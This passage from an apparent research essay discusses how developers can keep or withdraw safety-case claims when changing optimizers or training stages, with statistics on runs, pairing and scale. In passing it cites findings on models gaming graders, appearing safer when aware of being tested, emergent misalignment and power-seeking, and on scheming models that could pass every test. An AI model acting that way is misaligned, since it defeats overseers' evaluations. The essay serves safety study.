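The claim about random weights still holds after a switch to Muon, because drawing random weights doesn't involve an optimizer. But the grader gap in o3 grew during a single run, so the claim about graders doesn't hold under longer reinforcement learning.

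Developers will be tempted to keep too many claims after changing the optimizer, architecture or training stage, because withdrawing a claim can delay a release. A sensible default is to keep a claim only if someone can write down why the change doesn't affect it, and otherwise to measure again.

### Training runs are the unit, not prompts

Each training run gives one observation of what a method tends to produce, however many prompts the developer tries on the resulting model.

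In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) trained the small model Qwen3.5-2B with GRPO 60 times, each time from the same starting model and with the same 2,400 prompts in the same order. After each answer, the model gave itself a reward from 0 to 9. Half the runs used one question to ask for the reward, and half used another. The 60 final models all differed somewhat. One professed love for the universe, another sounded like a Party loyalist, and another produced incoherent strings of hyphenated words.

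Zhong found that the trained models were largely self-consistent. A researcher who tested only one of the 60 models, even with hundreds of questions, could therefore form a coherent picture that was wrong about the other 59.

Zhong calls this mostly a toy project. Runs probably diverge more when a model sets its own reward. How much they vary also depends on the starting model. *What am I, if not an AI?* describes reinforcement learning that discouraged two models from identifying as language models, without giving them a new persona. Mistral adopted the persona of a Catholic American woman in most runs, while Llama's personas varied more.

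More prompts can't make up for too few training runs. Suppose a model shows a trait in half its responses. Testing it on 10,000 prompts measures that model's rate to within about one percentage point. But if the rate has a standard deviation of 4 points across runs, two runs of the same recipe will differ by about 4.5 points on average.

Prompts are the right unit for some questions. A safety case is about one particular model, so if the developer can measure a property of that model directly, it doesn't matter what other training runs would have produced. Inductive bias matters when direct measurement isn't enough, for example because a scheming model could behave well in every test. The developer is then arguing from what the training method usually produces, and only more runs can support that argument.

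Some measures also vary more between runs than others. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed in accuracy by 7.7 points, more than the effect of any data or recipe change tested, while the length of the model's reasoning stayed between 132 and 152 words. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports a similar contrast for brief training on an artificial language before ordinary text. The average benchmark gain was between 1.7 and 1.9 points in all three runs, but the effect on a grammar test ranged from −0.3 to +0.9, so a single run could have shown either harm or benefit to grammar.

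### Illustration 1: a bias seen in ten of ten runs

Suppose a developer trains ten models and finds the claimed bias in all of them. If the method produces the bias in a share p of runs, the chance of this result is p¹⁰. The smallest p that gives it at least a 5% chance is

$$p=0.05^{1/10}\approx 0.74$$

The developer can therefore say, with 95% confidence, that the bias holds in at least 74% of runs. Functional safety uses the same calculation for "proven in use" claims, but counts uses instead of training runs.

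| Runs, all showing the bias | Smallest share of runs consistent with this |
|---|---|
| 3 | 37% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 29 | 90% |
| 299 | 99% |

The runs have to be independent in whatever the claim covers. Ten reinforcement learning runs that start from the same pretrained model provide ten observations of reinforcement learning but only one of pretraining. Independent pretraining runs exist mainly for small models. *PolyPythias* (2025) provides ten at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Training was highly consistent across most of them, but there were outliers, which a developer relying on a handful of runs could easily miss.

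### Illustration 2: five runs or twenty

Suppose instead that the developer measures a gap, such as the difference in how often a model takes a shortcut under two conditions. The gap varies between runs of the same method with a standard deviation s of 4 points. With n runs per method, the 95% uncertainty in the difference between the old and new methods is

$$\pm\,t\,s\sqrt{\frac{2}{n}}$$

Here t is a multiplier that corrects for estimating the variation from only a few runs. Increasing the runs per method from five to twenty lowers t from 2.31 to 2.02 and the uncertainty from about ±5.8 points to about ±2.6.

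Now suppose the safety case allows a change of up to 5 points. The developer should pass the new method only if the whole range of uncertainty lies within that limit. With five runs per method, the new method could not pass even if the two averages were identical. With twenty, it could pass if the averages differed by less than about 2.4 points.

Developers often use a weaker test, checking only whether the difference is statistically significant. If five runs per method gave a difference of 3 points, the range would be −2.8 to 8.8. The range includes zero, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes changes well above the limit. Treating this result as "no difference" would reward the developer for running a small experiment, since fewer runs make a significant result less likely.

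*SFT Leaves a Reproducible Signature in Activation Geometry* (2026) compared changes in a model's internal activations with the differences between five reinforcement-learning runs. Supervised fine-tuning changed the activations far more than the runs differed from one another, but none of the five runs stood out from that variation. The paper doesn't rule out a smaller effect of reinforcement learning.

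Pairing the runs can reduce the number needed. In each pair, both methods start from the same weights and see the data in the same order, which cancels some of the random variation. If the difference within pairs had a standard deviation of 2 points, five pairs would give an uncertainty of about 2.5 points, roughly as good as twenty unpaired runs per method. The developer has to check that pairing helps, because two optimizers may take such different paths that a shared start makes little difference.

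*When Does Muon Actually Win?* is a good example of how to design these tests. Akhtar and colleagues trained five matched pairs for each of four tasks. They fixed all their analysis rules before opening the official test data, then evaluated each chosen checkpoint once. A developer testing propensities could do the same, keeping some scenarios unopened until it has fixed the pass mark.

### Equal loss or equal compute

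Two training methods rarely reach the same loss with the same compute, so the developer has to decide what to hold equal. Matching compute, or comparing the two complete recipes, shows what will change in practice. Matching loss is better for finding out whether the optimizer itself tends toward a different solution.

In *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, the shorter pretraining runs ended at a loss of 2.943 with AdamW and 2.895 with Muon. Any difference in behaviour between those models could come from the optimizer or from the Muon model having learned more. Stopping the Muon run early would equalize the loss, but the unfinished run wouldn't be comparable with the finished AdamW run. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* reports that the ranking of two optimizers can reverse as the learning rate falls. A shorter Muon run that completes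 its own learning-rate schedule would be a fairer match.

Comparing models at equal loss is more useful for some changes than for others. In *Nexus* (2026), models trained with Muon and AdamW had similar average loss on downstream tasks once their pretraining loss was equal. But when *Post-LayerNorm Is Back* (2026) compared architectures, a wide 64-layer model reached a clearly lower training loss than a narrow 256-layer one and still did slightly worse on downstream tasks. Neither result is about propensities. A claim is therefore safer if it holds at both equal loss and equal compute than if it holds at only one.

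"Equal compute" also needs a definition. Akhtar and colleagues found that Muon had the lower test loss in all 20 pairs when both optimizers used the same amount of data. With equal training time, AdamW did better on both language models, because their Muon code processed data at less than half AdamW's speed. Faster Muon code could reverse the equal-time result without changing Muon's inductive bias.

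### Tuning each method fairly

Comparing two methods with identical settings can favor one of them. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* puts the best weight decay at about 0.6 for the optimizer Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. It also reports that tuning only the learning rate made a commonly used AdamW baseline up to twice as fast. A new optimizer could have beaten the original baseline without being any better than the tuned AdamW.

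Researchers should have the same opportunity to find good settings for each method. Akhtar and colleagues gave each optimizer 23 candidate configurations. When they simulated a developer who tried just one at random, Muon's result was on average 13.7% worse than its best candidate's, and AdamW's was 7.5% worse. With ten candidates, both shortfalls were below 1%. Too little tuning would therefore have hurt Muon more than AdamW.

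The developer should tune for loss or capability, never for the propensity it plans to test, because tuning for the propensity would select settings that make it look mild. It should also repeat the test at a few nearby learning rates. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that a slight increase in the learning rate reversed which of two datasets was better for a small model. If a conclusion about an optimizer changes as easily, it applies only to the learning rate at which it was tested.

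### Testing changes singly or together

The developer in the example is making three changes, each of which can be present or absent, so there are eight combinations. Testing the changes one at a time covers only four of them, including the old recipe, and cannot show how the changes interact.

Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 10% of its answers under the old recipe. The rate stays at 10% with Muon alone and with query and key normalization alone, but rises to 30% with both. Testing each change separately would miss this increase. Such an interaction is plausible because normalization affects how far an update rotates the weights, and Muon affects the update itself.

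Testing all eight combinations is also efficient. With five runs of each, or 40 in total, 20 runs include any given change and 20 don't. If the standard deviation is again 4 points, the average effect of each change has an uncertainty of about 2.6 points. Testing each change separately would take 80 runs to reach the same precision, 20 for each of four recipes. The interaction between two changes is harder to measure, with an uncertainty of about 5.2 points from the same 40 runs.

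The main question for a safety case is whether the complete new recipe gives different results from the old one. The developer can spend the 40 runs on those two recipes and test other combinations only if it finds a difference to explain. A pass would then cover the three changes only in combination. If the developer later drops one of them, the result should be void, because two of the changes might have had opposite effects that cancelled out.

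If the developer suspects the optimizer, it can also vary how often training uses it. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* trained some models using Muon with probability p at each step and AdamW otherwise. If a trait became steadily more common as p rose, that would be better evidence that Muon causes it than a comparison of only Muon with only AdamW.

A dummy change is another useful control. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) trained a model to box its answers to mathematics questions, then checked whether it also boxed other answers. It did so 10.3% of the time after training on examples alone, and 94.5% when each example also stated the rule. When an irrelevant sentence replaced the rule, the model still boxed other answers 62.5% of the time, which they could not explain. Without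 that control, they would probably have credited the rule with the whole improvement.

### Comparing checkpoints at stage boundaries

Measured safety can rise and fall between training stages, so the developer should choose the test points beforehand and use the same ones for both pipelines. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tracks the share of unsafe answers that 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 models give on two benchmarks.

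| Checkpoint | SORRY-Bench | AILuminate |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 39.0% | 35.4% |
| Instruct, after SFT | 3.0% | 4.8% |
| Instruct, after reinforcement learning | 3.9% | 9.8% |
| Think, after SFT | 8.9% | 13.8% |
| Think, after reinforcement learning | 7.6% | 15.3% |

The final Instruct model is much safer than the base model on both benchmarks, but less safe than the SFT checkpoint on both. Preference training raised the unsafe rate in both branches, and reinforcement learning then lowered it on SORRY-Bench.

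In Bharadwaj and Kirk's measurements of Olmo 3, verbalized evaluation awareness moved in the opposite direction to the SORRY-Bench rate at each stage. This would happen if awareness of being tested made the models look safer, but it could also be a coincidence. Measuring both at every stage boundary would at least show a developer whether the two are correlated in its own pipeline.

The choice of checkpoint within a stage can matter just as much. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026) uses 76 tasks to look for instrumental convergence, the tendency to seek things like power or survival because they help with almost any goal. In Olmo 3, signs of it became more common early in RLVR but fell below the SFT level by the end. A developer who chose the checkpoint after seeing these results could report either an increase or a decrease. The final decrease was statistically significant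 (p = 0.009), but the test sampled tasks rather than training runs, so it is evidence about this model and doesn't show that another run would end the same way.

Two models can also match after one training stage and diverge in the next. In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) continued pretraining a 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model for 500 million tokens, using web text in one branch and safety text in another. After identical SFT, the two branches were within about a point of each other on refusal, capability and instruction following. Identical preference training then reduced refusal of harmful requests by 32.2 points in the web branch and 24.0 points in the safety branch. The branches also diverged under GRPO.

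The effect nearly vanished when the safety text made up a much smaller fraction of pretraining, so it may be weak in models trained on trillions of tokens. It still means passing a test after SFT is no reason to skip it after reinforcement learning. De la Fuente and Conmy found that later fine-tuning on harmless examples could also erase an alignment behaviour while capabilities stayed intact, so the loss may not show up in capability scores.

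### Small models that can't show the effect

Some effects don't appear in small models. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and looked for misalignment in unrelated areas. Only two models, with 235 billion and 671 billion parameters, showed it in both of their training runs, and three others showed it in one run. A developer who used an 8-billion-parameter model as a stand-in would probably have declared the training safe.

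Short tests can miss the effect too. In one run of the largest model, misalignment appeared only after step 8 of 40, when the model had already learned 93% of the task. A developer who stopped once performance levelled off would have missed it.

A small model can even show the opposite effect from larger ones. In *Progressive Misalignment Can Emerge from Benign Recursive Self-Distillation* (2026), researchers repeatedly trained Qwen3 models on their own outputs. Misalignment increased more in larger models, up to 32 billion parameters, but decreased in the smallest, which had 0.6 billion.

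Testing at three or more model sizes is a partial safeguard. If the effect grows with size, the developer should move the claim to the withdrawn group, even if every small model passed. If the effect is absent at every size tested, the developer needs another reason to think that small models could have shown it.

### Measures that change their meaning

A test can also fail because the new method changes what the score means. Before training, Zhong's model always denied having feelings. Many of the trained versions claimed to have them, but many also tended to answer "Yes" to any question. Anyone who counted the claims without checking for this would have mistaken a habit of saying "Yes" for a belief about feelings.

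Automatic scoring has similar problems. In 70% of the Greek tests in *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, one set of models reasoned in Greek but left out the requested answer line, which the scorer was supposed to read. Training aimed at this formatting problem reduced this to 26%. A developer who looked only at the scores would have mistaken the formatting change for a large change in ability.

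Measures based on weights or curvature can be misleading in the same way, such as when someone uses ordinary sharpness to analyze Adam or treats weight size as a measure of simplicity in a normalized layer.

The best check is to test the measure on models that were trained with the new method and for which the developer already knows the correct result. Højmark and colleagues did this for the grader gap by training models to please a known authority. Comparing the measure with a second one that works differently also helps. Lu and colleagues detected refusals by looking for ten phrases, such as "I cannot", near the start of a response. A separate classifier agreed with this method on 97% to 99% of responses.

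### When nobody can repeat the full run

No developer will pretrain a frontier model twenty times to meet a reviewer's request, so most evidence about methods will have to come from smaller models. This makes transfer across scale the weakest part of the procedure.

*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) explains that researchers can train many small models under controlled conditions, and so can show that a change causes an effect at that size. But small models alone can't show whether the effect carries over to a large one, so researchers also have to test it at a larger scale.

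Small models have fairly often predicted the pretraining loss of larger ones. König and colleagues cite a case where researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. Predictions across different training recipes, which the developer needs here, have been less reliable. An effect can also shrink with scale while keeping its direction. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, the speed advantage of optimizers like Muon over well-tuned AdamW fell from about 1.4 times at 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

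Wang and colleagues made small models better guides to choosing training data for larger ones by lowering the small models' learning rate. They ranked 23 datasets using a model with 125 million parameters and compared the ranking with that of a carefully tuned model with 1 billion. The rankings often differed when the small model was trained at a standard learning rate, but their correlation was above 0.95 when it was trained at a tiny one. This remedy doesn't suit claims about implicit bias, because the learning rate is part of what produces the bias, as Das and colleagues showed with image classifiers.

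*Predicting LLM Reasoning Performance with Small Proxy Model* (2025) suggests using a different measure on the small model, one that tracks the large model's score. To choose it, a developer needs results from several large models, which are easy to find for reasoning benchmarks, but very few exist for reward-seeking.

The variation between runs may not transfer either. Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the word predictions of models trained from different seeds. Late in training, the larger models' predictions became more alike again, but the smaller models' never did. The standard deviation measured across runs of a small model could therefore be too high for a frontier model. Agreement was also lower on rare words than on common ones, so an average over ordinary text might hide the variation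 that matters most for safety.

The developer can still get more evidence from its one large run by repeating only the last part of training, which takes little compute. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) did this with a 1.6-billion-parameter model, starting from a checkpoint 90% of the way through training and finishing the run three times on different data. The average benchmark score had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This method misses any differences that arise in the first 90% of training, so for a path-dependent trait it gives a minimum estimate of the variation.

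Repeating only the later stages is another option. Pretraining accounted for over 95% of DeepSeek-V3's training cost, according to *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, so several rounds of post-training from the same pretrained model would have added comparatively little. The saving is smaller for models that go through much heavier reinforcement learning, and these repeats can't test the effect of a new pretraining optimizer.

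Existing models can also help predict the results of a new run. In *What Will Post-Training Fix?* (2026), one earlier checkpoint was a better predictor than any signal from the starting model of which problems a new reinforcement-learning run would improve on. The correlation was 0.37 for one starting model and 0.28 for another. At best, that explains about 14% of the variation, so these predictions can help decide what to test first but can't replace the test.

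Small models are more useful for overturning a claim than for confirming it. For example, the claim that models prefer intended features to shortcuts under any optimizer is false if small models trained with Muon prefer the shortcuts. If the small models prefer the intended features, the large model could still prefer the shortcuts. Small models can also show which of several changes caused a problem, because only with small models is it practical to test all eight combinations of changed and unchanged optimizer, architecture and training stage.

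They can't replace a test of the actual model for a claim the developer has withdrawn. For reward-seeking, the developer can measure the grader gap on the finished model and report the result as a fact about that model. For scheming, there may be no adequate test at any size. If there isn't, the developer should leave the claim out and rely on control measures.
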